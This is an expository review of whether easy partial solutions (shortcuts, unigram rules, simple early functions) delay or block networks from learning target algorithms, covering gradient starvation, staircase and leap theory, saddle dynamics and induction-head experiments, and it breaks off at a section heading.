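# Do easy partial solutions delay or block the learning of better algorithms in neural networks?

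## What counts as an easy partial solution, and how to tell whether it gets in the way

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the function gives the right outputs on a set of examples. Often several rules fit most of the examples. An easy partial solution is a rule that a network learns quickly and that reduces its errors, but that is wrong or incomplete on some inputs. The target algorithm is the rule the designers want, which is right on all inputs. Networks commonly learn an easy partial solution first, and it is an open question whether doing so delays, blocks, helps or doesn't affect the learning of the target algorithm.

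Take a task that Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, gave to small networks. The input is five integers from 0 to 19, and the network must answer whether their sum is even or odd (the parity of the sum). Chou and Hoang chose the training examples so that in 90% of them the parity of the largest integer gives the same answer. Three inputs of this kind:

| Input | Largest integer | Sum | Does the largest give the right answer? |
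|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 14, 6, 1 | 14 (even) | 32 (even) | yes |
| 2, 17, 4, 10, 6 | 17 (odd) | 39 (odd) | yes |
| 5, 12, 18, 0, 4 | 18 (even) | 39 (odd) | no |

A model that finds the largest number and checks whether it is odd scores 90% on such data without adding the numbers. This is a shortcut, an easy partial solution that relies on a cue that only correlates with the right answer. The property that determines the answer, here the sum, is the core feature. Shortcut strength, written r, is the share of training examples on which the shortcut is right, here 0.9. The remaining examples, like the third row, are counterexamples. Chou and Hoang used 16,384 training examples, so at r = 0.9 about 1,640 of them contradict the shortcut.

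### How training works

Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how badly the network is doing. The usual loss for a task like this is cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over the examples, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A model that gives a probability of 50% to each answer on every example has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A model that follows the shortcut with 90% confidence has a loss of $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.33$. So the shortcut alone removes more than half of the loss, and removing the rest requires either learning the target algorithm or memorizing the counterexamples one by one.

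Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. It repeats the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the update goes the other way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Either way the update depends only on the local slope. A rule that pays off after a few small changes therefore has a head start over one that pays off only when many parts are in place.

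The networks in the example are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each item of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Inside each layer, attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions and brings in a weighted average of their contents. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the largest integer gathers enough information for the shortcut, but computing the sum requires information from all five integers. Chou and Hoang's models had one or two layers, with one or two heads in each.

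Researchers hold some examples back from training to test whether the learned rule carries over to them. An ordinary test set would not expose the shortcut well, because the shortcut scores 90% on that too. Chou and Hoang instead tested on 2,048 counterexamples to the shortcut. A network that has learned to add gets 100% of them right, one that guesses gets about half, and one that follows the shortcut gets almost none. A score near zero is therefore evidence that the network is following the shortcut, not just that training failed.

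The loss rarely falls at a steady rate. In many runs it barely falls for a stretch, called a plateau, and then drops suddenly. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, reduced to its remainder after division by 17. The first output is instead a copy of the first number. The network soon got that output right but did poorly on the others, and the loss hardly moved between roughly step 50 and step 150. Copying the first number is an easy partial solution because it leaves most of the task undone, but it is not a shortcut, because it is the correct way to produce the first output.

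### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple functions first and to prefer them. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) gave an early statement of it in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. They trained networks on tasks such as telling animals from objects in small photographs, and measured how much of each network's performance could be explained by a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. At the start of training, the linear classifier explained almost all of it. On one image task, by their information-theoretic measure, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance at the end of this first phase, compared with 31% for an arbitrary classifier of equal accuracy. The network also retained what it learned in the linear phase,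 even after fitting every training example.

Later work described the same progression in terms of the data. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained one network on real photographs and an identical one on artificial images that preserved only the averages and covariances of the pixels in each class. The two did equally well on real photographs for about 50 steps. Networks trained on better imitations kept pace for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on real images, then edited test images of one class to have the low-order pixel statistics of another. The networks classified the edited images by the borrowed statistics early in training but not late in training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues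 (2026), in *Position*, summarize evidence that language models go through a similar sequence, with predictions that first track the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words), then of pairs, then of triples.

The simplest early solution ignores the input and always gives the same answer. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks begin with the best constant answer, which for squared error is the average of the training labels. They also found that people learning the same kind of task over three days relied on a similar solution early on.

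"Simple" has no single meaning in this literature. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several notions that are not equivalent, including slow variation across inputs and a small number of linear pieces. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, count the units (such as neurons or attention heads) that a function needs. Here it is safer to define "easy" as quick to learn, which can be measured. How quickly a network learns a rule depends on the training method as well as the rule. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that, in a simple linear network, ordinary gradient descent learns the components of a task one at a time, from strongest to weakest, while spectral gradient descent learns them together. The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression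 Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that a learner moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only once there is enough data for the better fit to outweigh the added complexity, and networks did so on their partly synthetic benchmark.

### Four outcomes

All of this concerns the order in which networks learn rules, not how an early rule affects the learning of a later one. Measuring that effect takes two sets of training runs, one in which the easy solution is useful and one in which it is not. Let $T_1$ be the number of steps needed to reach the target algorithm in the first set, $T_0$ the number in the second, and $B$ the training budget.

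| Outcome | Observation that establishes it |
|---|---|
| Delay | The network learns the target both ways, but sooner without the easy solution: $T_0 < T_1 \le B$ |
| Block | The network learns the target only without the easy solution: $T_0 \le B < T_1$ |
| Coexistence without harm | The network learns the target both ways in about the same time: $T_0 \approx T_1 \le B$ |
| Help | The network learns the target sooner with the easy solution, or only with it: $T_1 \le B$ and $T_1 < T_0$ |

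An easy solution that helps in this sense is a stepping stone. If the network fails under both conditions, we can't tell from the comparison what effect the easy solution has.

Whether a partial solution counts as a block depends on the training budget, since a run that fails for 15,000 passes through the data might succeed after 50,000. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights can also end differently, so a fair test compares distributions of learning times or the shares of runs that succeed (Chou and Hoang used 30 runs per setting on their main tasks). Coexistence without harm is the hardest outcome to establish, because it requires showing that there is no difference. Nakkiran and colleagues showed that a linear rule coexists with a better classifier by surviving inside it, but they could not tell from those runs whether the rule was harmless, because every network had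 gone through the linear phase.

One strategy can help another emerge early in training and still compete with it at the end. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies a small transformer that sees two labelled images and must label a third. It can copy the label of the matching image, or it can recall the third image's label from training and check that this label is one of the two shown. Copying appeared first and later gave way to recall. The two strategies shared the transformer's second layer, and copying emerged quickly only because recall was slowly developing alongside it. Because the help came from recall, copying was not a stepping stone towards the final solution.

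### Why order of arrival is not enough

If a network follows the shortcut for 3,000 steps and then learns to add, it may have needed that long to learn addition anyway, so the timing alone doesn't show that the shortcut delayed it.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a task with no easy partial solution. The input is a string of n random bits, and the label is the parity of k of them, which the network must identify. The parity of any wrong subset has zero correlation with the label, even if the subset is only one bit off, so a partly correct answer predicts no better than chance. Networks trained on this task still had long plateaus followed by sudden success, after a number of steps that grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. They made progress throughout the plateau, but it showed up in quantities other than the loss. A long plateau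 can therefore occur without an easy partial solution to cause it.

An easy rule that is present during a plateau may not be what causes it. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention their pair-sum network gave to the correct positions by ten from the first training step, the plateau got shorter. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau considerably longer. Starting with the finished attention pattern removed the plateau, but starting with the finished feed-forward block (the part that processes each position after attention) did not, so the slow part was learning which positions to attend to. Gopalani and Hu did not prevent the network from copying the first number, so it remains unknown whether copying also lengthened the plateau.

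Settling that requires a removal experiment, which compares training with and without a useful easy solution while keeping the target algorithm, model and test the same. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) provides a clear example. Each training sequence came from its own Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The target algorithm looks back through the sequence and counts which symbols followed the current symbol. The easy solution counts how common each symbol is, and the networks performed at about the level of this solution for a long time. Edelman and colleagues then trained networks on chains where these overall counts don't help predict the next symbol, and tested them on the original kind. These networks learned much faster, which is evidence that the easy solution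 had delayed learning.

Changing the data to remove an easy solution always changes something else too. In the sum-parity task, setting r to 0.5 makes the shortcut useless, but it also raises the share of counterexamples from a tenth to a half. The test consists entirely of counterexamples, so training now resembles the test more closely. One would expect this to improve test results, but the two-layer networks did worse. Researchers can instead keep the data the same and reweight the loss, or disable part of the network, though these methods have different side effects. A finding is more reliable if it holds under more than one kind of removal.

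### Three meanings of "attractor"

Writers on this subject often call the easy solution an attractor. Chou and Hoang, for instance, write that in a one-layer network the shortcut "has the stronger attractor". "Attractor" can mean at least three things.

An easy partial solution can be a stable minimum, a setting of the weights that training never leaves because every small change raises the loss. *Why Deep Learning Generalizes* (2022) uses the standard term "basin of attraction" for the region from which training leads to such a point. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports such basins for networks that rely on a heuristic. With longer training, some networks near the edge of their group drifted towards the larger group, but those near the middle settled more firmly into their own.

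It can also mean a flat region that training leaves slowly. Zhang and colleagues prove that a solution where a small network stops learning reappears in any larger network of the same type as a point where the gradient is zero. In the larger network, that point is typically a saddle, where the loss can still decrease in at least one direction. Training slows near the saddle but eventually leaves it without intervention. In the linear case that *To Use or not to Use Muon* describes, the escape time is proportional to 1/s, where s is the strength of the next component to be learned. Spectral gradient descent avoids these saddles and is faster, though the same paper warns that learning simple things first often serves as a useful curriculum.

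An easy partial solution can also be a behaviour that training stops correcting. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) studies transformers that continue number sequences in which a fixed formula gives each term from the few before it. A second formula also gives the right terms, but it reaches further back, so it works only once enough of the sequence is available. A network that uses this shortcut makes mistakes on the first few predictions, and these mistakes persist because the loss on all the later ones is low. Giving more weight to the early positions suppressed the phase in which the network used the shortcut. Gradient starvation, in which one feature weakens the learning signal for another because it already fits the examples, also fits this definition.

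The three meanings can overlap. At r = 1 there are no counterexamples, so a network that follows the shortcut perfectly is at a minimum of the loss and also gets no correction from the data. A flat stretch of test scores, of any length, is consistent with all three. The meanings differ in how the network responds to a change in training. More training time is enough to leave a flat region but not a stable minimum, and extra weight on the counterexamples should work best where the data had stopped correcting the error. The later sections therefore sort their evidence by these meanings.

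## Theory: why an early solution can weaken or strengthen the signal for a better one

An easy partial solution removes much of the loss, which changes the gradient signal to the weights the network isn't yet using. In the theory of gradient starvation, this signal gets weaker because the easy solution has already corrected the errors that would have driven the network to learn the better feature. The signal can instead get stronger in the theory of staircase functions, where the easy solution picks out inputs that the better one also needs.

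### Gradient starvation

The two possible labels are $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The network computes a raw score $f$, called the logit, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ converts it into the probability of the label $+1$. The cross-entropy loss on one example is then $\ln(1+e^{-yf})$. Its slope with respect to $f$ has size $\sigma(-yf)$, which is one minus the probability the network gave to the correct label. This size scales the example's contribution to the weight update. It is 0.5 when the network is undecided and 0.01 when the network is right with 99% confidence, whichever feature the confidence comes from.

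Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the effect its name. They analysed a network with one hidden layer. Every example of one class contains a common feature, and a fraction $q$ of them also contains a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so each is a perfect sign of the label. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how strongly a hidden neuron responds to the common and the rare feature, and let $z$ be the weight on that neuron's output. Then

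$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{q\,z}{1+e^{z(\alpha+\beta)}}.$$

The response to the common feature is in the denominator. Once that feature alone gives 99% confidence, $z\alpha$ is about 4.6, and the gradient on a still small $\beta$ is one fiftieth of what it would be at $\alpha = 0$ with the same $z$.

This implies an upper limit on how well the network has learned the rare feature when training stops. If $q = 0.1$ and training stops at 99.99% confidence, the network gives the right class a probability of at most 72% for an input that has only the rare feature. Some of that gap comes from rarity, since a feature present in a tenth of the examples would be slow to learn even without a competitor. The theorem doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of competition, because it compares two features in a single run. A removal experiment would compare the same feature in two runs, with and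 without the competitor. The proof also needs strong assumptions, such as that each hidden neuron responds to only one class from the start.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs by brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats. A standard deep network trained on these photographs scored 100% on test photographs altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones. Brightness here is a shortcut with r = 1, and the network relied on it completely.

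In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in two dimensions. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them by a small margin, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. The curved boundary did not return with longer training, a different optimizer, a different architecture or any of several standard regularizers (additions to training meant to improve generalization).

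Their main theorem holds under three assumptions. The network is so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights (the neural tangent kernel regime), there are two classes, and there are two features. A feature in this theory is a direction obtained from a singular value decomposition of the network's gradients. Its strength is the singular value $s_j$, which is not the same thing as the shortcut strength r. Let $z_j^*$ be the response of the fully trained network to feature $j$. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

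$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens when $s_1 > s_2$ and each example consists mostly of one feature with a little of the other mixed in.

The theorem describes where training ends. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem does not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. The theorem's loss also includes a penalty on large weights, and in the linear regime such a loss has only one minimum, so the end point cannot depend on which feature the network learned first. Strictly, the theorem is therefore about a strong feature rather than an early one, and it does not show how long a delay would last.

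Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion without using the term "starvation". If a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) can separate the classes, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on the one direction that separates them, no matter how many complex features the data also contain.

### Spectral decoupling

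Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy that limits how confident the network can become. Spectral decoupling replaces the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the logits:

$$L = \sum_i \ln\!\left(1+e^{-y_i f_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f_i^2.$$

With the usual penalty, the error remaining on one example depends on the errors remaining on others that share its features. The new penalty removes this dependence from the equations. If the network is flexible enough, every example's logit then ends at the same distance $m$ from zero, on the correct side, where $\sigma(-m) = \lambda m$. For $\lambda = 0.01$, $m$ is about 3.4, which is a confidence of about 97%. A straight boundary between the crescents gives large logits to distant points and small ones to nearby points, so logits of equal size require a curved boundary, which the network learned under this penalty.

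In a larger experiment, networks had to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test images, compared with 68.4% for one with spectral decoupling and 73.0% for one trained on grey images. The network with spectral decoupling had also learned to use colour, but its colour-based predictions were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh them.

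Two details of the set-up limit what we can conclude from these numbers. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, which would favour colour even without starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned every method with access to the test images. They saw a large gain on photographs of faces too. The task there was to recognize blond hair, and blond men made up 0.85% of the training set. Accuracy on the worst-scoring group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

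Spectral decoupling doesn't help the network learn the core feature if the shortcut matches that feature on every training example, because the network can give all examples equal logits using the shortcut alone.

### A worked illustration

A small calculation shows how the size of the effect depends on shortcut strength. It is an illustration and not a model of any particular network. Let the core feature $c$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and always equal to the label. Let the shortcut $s$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and equal to the label with probability r. The logit is

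$$f = a\,s + b\,c,$$

and the model has not yet begun to use the core feature, so $b = 0$. The push on $b$ is the average error over the examples. The shortcut is right on a share r of them, where the error is $\sigma(-a)$, and wrong on the rest, where the error is $\sigma(a)$:

$$\text{push on } b = r\,\sigma(-a) + (1-r)\,\sigma(a).$$

At the start $a = 0$ and the push is 0.5. Training then adjusts $a$ until the model's confidence in the shortcut matches the shortcut's accuracy, $\sigma(a) = r$. At this calibrated point, the push has fallen to $r(1-r) + (1-r)r = 2r(1-r)$.

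| Shortcut strength r | Push on b once the shortcut is calibrated | Share of the initial push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (useless) | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 4% |
| 1 | tends to 0 as a grows | tends to 0 |

An imperfect shortcut therefore weakens the signal for the core feature, and a perfect one removes it. At r = 0.9, half of the remaining signal comes from the counterexamples, which make up only a tenth of the data. Pezeshki and colleagues retell a thought experiment about the perfect case, in which a network learns chess from a book that marks every best move with a red arrow. Once the network has learned to follow the arrows, it makes no errors on the book's games from which it could learn to play.

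With squared error, the push on $b$ also falls, from 1 to $4r(1-r)$, which is the same proportional drop as with cross-entropy at every $r$. The size of the drop depends on how often the two features give the same answer.

The calculation treats the core feature as a ready-made input, so it leaves out the work of constructing that feature in the earlier layers. If the feature were available from the start, the shortcut would not be learned first. At $a = b = 0$ and $r = 0.9$, the push on $b$ is 0.5 and the push on $a$ is only 0.4, because the counterexamples pull $a$ the other way. A real network learns a shortcut first because it can compute the shortcut sooner, and $2r(1-r)$ is the signal that remains by the time the core feature becomes usable.

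As long as r is below 1, the push on $b$ stays positive in this model, so the core feature eventually outweighs the shortcut. Once $b$ exceeds $a$, the model gets the counterexamples right too. Meanwhile, $a$ shrinks only to half its calibrated value, so the shortcut never disappears. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports a similar pattern in trained networks. Stronger or simpler misleading features slowed the learning of the core features, and the networks kept the misleading features even after fully learning the core ones.

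### Staircases and leaps

Now take a target that has parts of different difficulty. The input is a string of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and only the first three matter. Compare two targets:

$$g(x) = x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad h(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3.$$

The first is a parity, the kind of function on which Barak and colleagues saw long plateaus. The second contains the same product and two easier terms. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) calls functions like $h$ staircases because each term adds one variable to the previous one.

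We can see why the easier terms help in a single neuron that computes $\phi(w \cdot x)$, where $\phi$ is a smooth nonlinear function and the weights $w$ start out small. Each training step changes weight $w_i$ by an amount proportional to the average of $y\,\phi'(w\cdot x)\,x_i$ over the inputs. While the weights are near zero, $\phi'$ is almost constant, so the change depends almost entirely on how strongly $x_i$ by itself correlates with the label.

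- For $g$, that correlation is zero for every input. The push on $w_3$ comes only from a much smaller term proportional to $w_1w_2$. The starting weights are about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so this term is about $1/d$, or 0.01 with 100 inputs.
- For $h$, the term $x_1$ gives $w_1$ a push of full size, so $w_1$ grows at once. Now $\phi'$ varies with $x_1$, and the term $x_1x_2$ gives $w_2$ a push proportional to $w_1$. When $w_2$ has grown too, the push on $w_3$ is again proportional to $w_1w_2$, but that product is no longer small.

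Learning $x_1$ leaves the error due to the product $x_1x_2x_3$ intact, because $x_1$ and the product agree on exactly half of the inputs (r = 0.5 in the illustration above). It also picks out $x_1$ as a variable for the network to combine with others.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, relaxed the definition so that a term can build on any variables from earlier terms. They proved that a two-layer network in a certain large-width limit can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to $d$ only if the target has this property. The property is also nearly sufficient; the exceptions are targets whose coefficients balance in special ways.

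*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) then generalized the idea. The leap of a target is the largest number of new variables that any one term adds, when the terms are put in the order that makes this number smallest. According to the paper, a target with leap $L$ takes about $d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$ training steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Steps |
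|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | $d^2$ |
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | $d$ |
| $x_1x_2\cdots x_8$ | 8 | $d^7$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4 + x_1x_2\cdots x_8$ | 4 | $d^3$ |

With 100 inputs, adding a single intermediate term to the eight-variable product cuts the estimate from about $10^{14}$ steps to about $10^6$.

This is a conjecture in general, but Abbe and colleagues proved it for a class of targets with normally distributed inputs, where the leap also counts powers of a variable. Their proof covers two-layer networks trained with squared loss on a fresh example at every step. It assumes that the layers are trained one at a time, that projection keeps the weights bounded, and that the number of relevant variables stays fixed as $d$ grows. Abbe and colleagues also conjecture that reusing examples reduces the data required. In experiments on Boolean functions, described in the next section,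 networks trained in more ordinary ways show the same contrast.

An easy term helps mainly by revealing which inputs matter. Abbe and colleagues point out that this may not be enough when many inputs matter. They describe a target with leap 1 that combines simple terms, which reveal all the relevant inputs, with a parity of many of those inputs. A network could identify the inputs quickly, but the parity could still be hard for it to compute.

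The comparison between $g$ and $h$ also differs from a removal experiment because adding $x_1$ to the target changes what the network must output. This makes $x_1$ a correct part of $h$, not a shortcut. The theory applies to shortcuts only to the extent that the shortcut makes the network use inputs, or compute intermediate results, that the target algorithm also requires. Colour in the digit task does not help in this way, because recognizing a digit's shape does not involve its colour.

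### Why a saddle delays and a minimum blocks

Abbe and colleagues describe training on these targets as saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The loss drops as the network fits the terms it can currently learn, then plateaus until the network learns the next group of variables. In one simulation with $d = 100$ inputs and terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, the plateaus lasted roughly $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps, consistent with leaps of 4, 4 and 5.

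Near a saddle, gradient descent amplifies a small movement $u$ towards the better solution:

$$u(t) = u_0\,e^{\kappa t}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the strength of the signal. The time until $u$ reaches a noticeable size is $\ln(1/u_0)/\kappa$, which is finite but long if $\kappa$ is small. A saddle can therefore block learning only if the training budget runs out first. At a minimum of the loss, by contrast, the exponent is negative in every direction, and any small movement dies away.

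Gradient starvation can lengthen the plateau. Suppose that the core feature in the illustration has to pass through two layers, so that its weight is a product $b = vu$, and that both factors start near zero. The calibrated shortcut is then a saddle point, and $v$ and $u$ grow away from it at the rate $\kappa = 2r(1-r)$. If the network calibrates the shortcut quickly, the plateau lasts $1/(4r(1-r))$ times as long as it would with a useless shortcut, which is 2.8 times as long at $r = 0.9$ and 25 times as long at $r = 0.99$.

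Zhang and colleagues explain why training passes near these saddles. Two units with equal weights receive equal gradients and stay equal, so a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time. Training leaves the saddle when one more unit, or one more direction in the weights, starts to develop separately.

Which component grows first depends on the architecture. In linear networks, the direction with the strongest correlation in the data grows fastest, and extra width hardly changes the plateaus. In a simplified form of attention, the head with the largest starting weights outgrows the others. Adding heads shortens the plateaus in this case, because the starting weights lie closer together. Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus in both architectures, and a network with very large starting weights generally does not move from saddle to saddle.

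Depth can greatly increase the time a network spends at a saddle. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) calculated how long a deep network stays at its first saddle, where its output is close to zero. If only one layer starts with small weights of size $\varepsilon$, the time does not depend on $\varepsilon$. With two such layers it grows as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and with $m \geq 3$ as $\varepsilon^{-(m-2)}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, going from three such layers to four multiplies the time by about a hundred, ignoring constants. The time is also inversely proportional to the linear correlation between input and label. The theory requires this correlation to be above zero, so it does not cover a pure parity.

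Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved that an early solution can also permanently block a better one. Their data set has three points that form a V, with inputs near −1, 0 and 1 and outputs near 1, 0 and 1. Two ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged, can fit these points. But a network that starts with sufficiently small weights converges to the best straight-line fit, which is nearly flat at a height of about two thirds, and stays there no matter how many neurons it has or how long it trains.

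At the start of training, while the weights are still tiny, all the neurons that can raise the output turn towards the same direction, and from then on they act as a single neuron. To fit the V, the network needs a neuron that points in a different direction. The only other neurons that can still move are those that lower the output, and bringing in any of them raises the loss at first. The network therefore fails because its neurons are no longer varied enough, and not because of starvation, since the errors on the three points remain large.

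The proof assumes smooth, noiseless training on all the data at once, and choosing examples at random may change the result. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models parts of a network as competing strategies. In that model, training on the full data set favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours core features.

### Predictions for a removal experiment

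The theories disagree about what such an experiment should show.

| Theory | Prediction for removal from the start | A further check |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient starvation | The network learns the target sooner, and the gain rises steeply as r approaches 1 | Extra weight on the counterexamples should also help, with the shortcut still in place |
| Staircase and leap | The network learns the target later, or not within the budget, if the easy solution involves inputs the target needs | The loss of speed should grow with the number of irrelevant inputs |
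| Easy solution as a saddle | The plateau gets shorter, unless the network meets an equally slow saddle without the easy solution | More steps should be enough by themselves |
| Easy solution as a minimum | The network succeeds where it failed before | More steps should not help, and removal late in training may come too late |

Starvation and staircase effects can occur in the same task. For the sum-parity task of Chou and Hoang, the illustration predicts that the shortcut makes the plateau 2.8 times as long at r = 0.9. But the shortcut also requires the network to read one of the integers in the sum, which could help it learn the better solution. Their two-layer networks did worse without the shortcut, so either this help outweighed the starvation or some other effect of changing the data did.

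## Toy tasks in which removing the easy solution speeds up learning

In some toy tasks, networks learn the target algorithm sooner when researchers make the easy solution useless, and sometimes they learn it only then. Removing the easy solution helped in each of these experiments, but the experiments differ in what else the removal changed, and so in how much of the gain we can credit to the absence of the easy solution.

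### Two rules for predicting a Markov chain

In the Markov-chain task of Edelman and colleagues, a two-layer transformer reads a sequence of 100 symbols and predicts what comes next. Most of the experiments use two or three different symbols. Each sequence has its own random transition probabilities, so the network can't memorize them and has to estimate them from the sequence.

The easy solution is the unigram rule, which counts how often each symbol has occurred. The target algorithm is the bigram rule, which counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Suppose the sequence so far is

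A B A B A A B A B A

The unigram rule finds six As and four Bs, so it predicts A with a probability of about 60%. The bigram rule starts from the current symbol, which is A. There are five earlier As, and the symbol after them was B four times and A once. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate adds one to each count:

$$P(\text{B after A}) = \frac{4+1}{5+2} \approx 71\%.$$

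The two rules make opposite predictions here, and the bigram rule is the right one.

Edelman and colleagues measured throughout training how far the network's predicted probabilities were from those of each rule. At first the network gave every symbol the same probability. Its predictions then quickly approached the unigram rule, and the loss stayed close to that rule's loss for a long time. Then the loss dropped suddenly, and the predictions moved from the unigram rule to the bigram rule. Ten networks with different random seeds all went through these stages, although the final drop came at different times.

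By the end of training, the attention heads had formed an induction head, a two-layer circuit. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and records which symbol was there. In the second layer, the current symbol attends to the positions whose recorded symbol matches it. A one-layer transformer can't do this. Even with eight times as much training, one-layer networks did not noticeably improve on the unigram rule.

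### Why the second layer has to align first

To see why the network passes through the unigram rule, Edelman and colleagues analysed a minimal model with two sets of weights. A vector $v$ stands in for the first layer, and $v_j$ is the weight on looking back $j-1$ positions. A matrix $W$ stands in for the second layer, and its entries measure how well one symbol matches another. If the current symbol is $x_p$, the score for symbol $i$ is

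$$f_i = \sum_{t:\,x_t=i}\;\sum_{j} v_j\,W_{x_p,\,x_{t-j+1}}.$$

Each rule corresponds to a simple setting of these weights. The unigram rule results when only $v_1$ is nonzero and all entries of $W$ are equal, so that every occurrence of $i$ adds the same amount. The bigram rule results when only $v_2$ is nonzero and $W$ is the identity matrix, so that an occurrence of $i$ counts only when the symbol before it matches the current symbol.

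In the analysis, all entries of $W$ start out equal, so every symbol matches every symbol equally well. It therefore makes no difference which symbol the first layer fetches, and the gradient on $v$ contains no information about the right distance to look back. This gradient is largest for $v_1$ and falls off with distance. The gradient on $W$ is informative from the start. With two symbols, the entries that match a symbol with itself grow about four times as much in the first step as the others. $v_2$ becomes the largest entry of $v$ only in the second step, once $W$ distinguishes the symbols.

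If $W$ changes slowly, the model for a while has a large $v_1$ and a nearly uniform $W$, which is the unigram rule. Edelman and colleagues believe that a similar mechanism operates in the full transformer. The analysis predicts that the weights for looking back one, three and five positions rise together, although only the first is useful. The transformers showed the same alternating pattern shortly before the final drop in the loss, which is one sign of a similar mechanism.

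The minimal model can represent the unigram rule but spends little or no time using it during training. An available easy solution is therefore not enough to cause a plateau. Plateaus also seem to depend on how quickly the layers learn relative to each other.

Transformers that do reach the unigram rule stay there for a long time. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) give a reason in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*. The gradient on a weight is the prediction error times the prediction's sensitivity to that weight, averaged over examples. A network at the unigram rule makes large errors, overestimating the probability of A after one symbol and underestimating it after the other. But at this point the sensitivity does not depend on the current symbol, so the errors cancel in the average and the gradient is close to zero. Varre and colleagues proved this for a simplified two-layer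 transformer, in the limit of very long sequences and very large weights. The same holds for rules that look back further but not far enough. When they trained networks on sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous three, the test loss plateaued near the losses of the rules that use zero, one and two of those symbols.

The unigram rule thus lies in a flat region of the loss that training eventually leaves. The gradient is small there because large errors cancel out, not because the errors have shrunk, as they do in gradient starvation.

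### Training without a unigram signal

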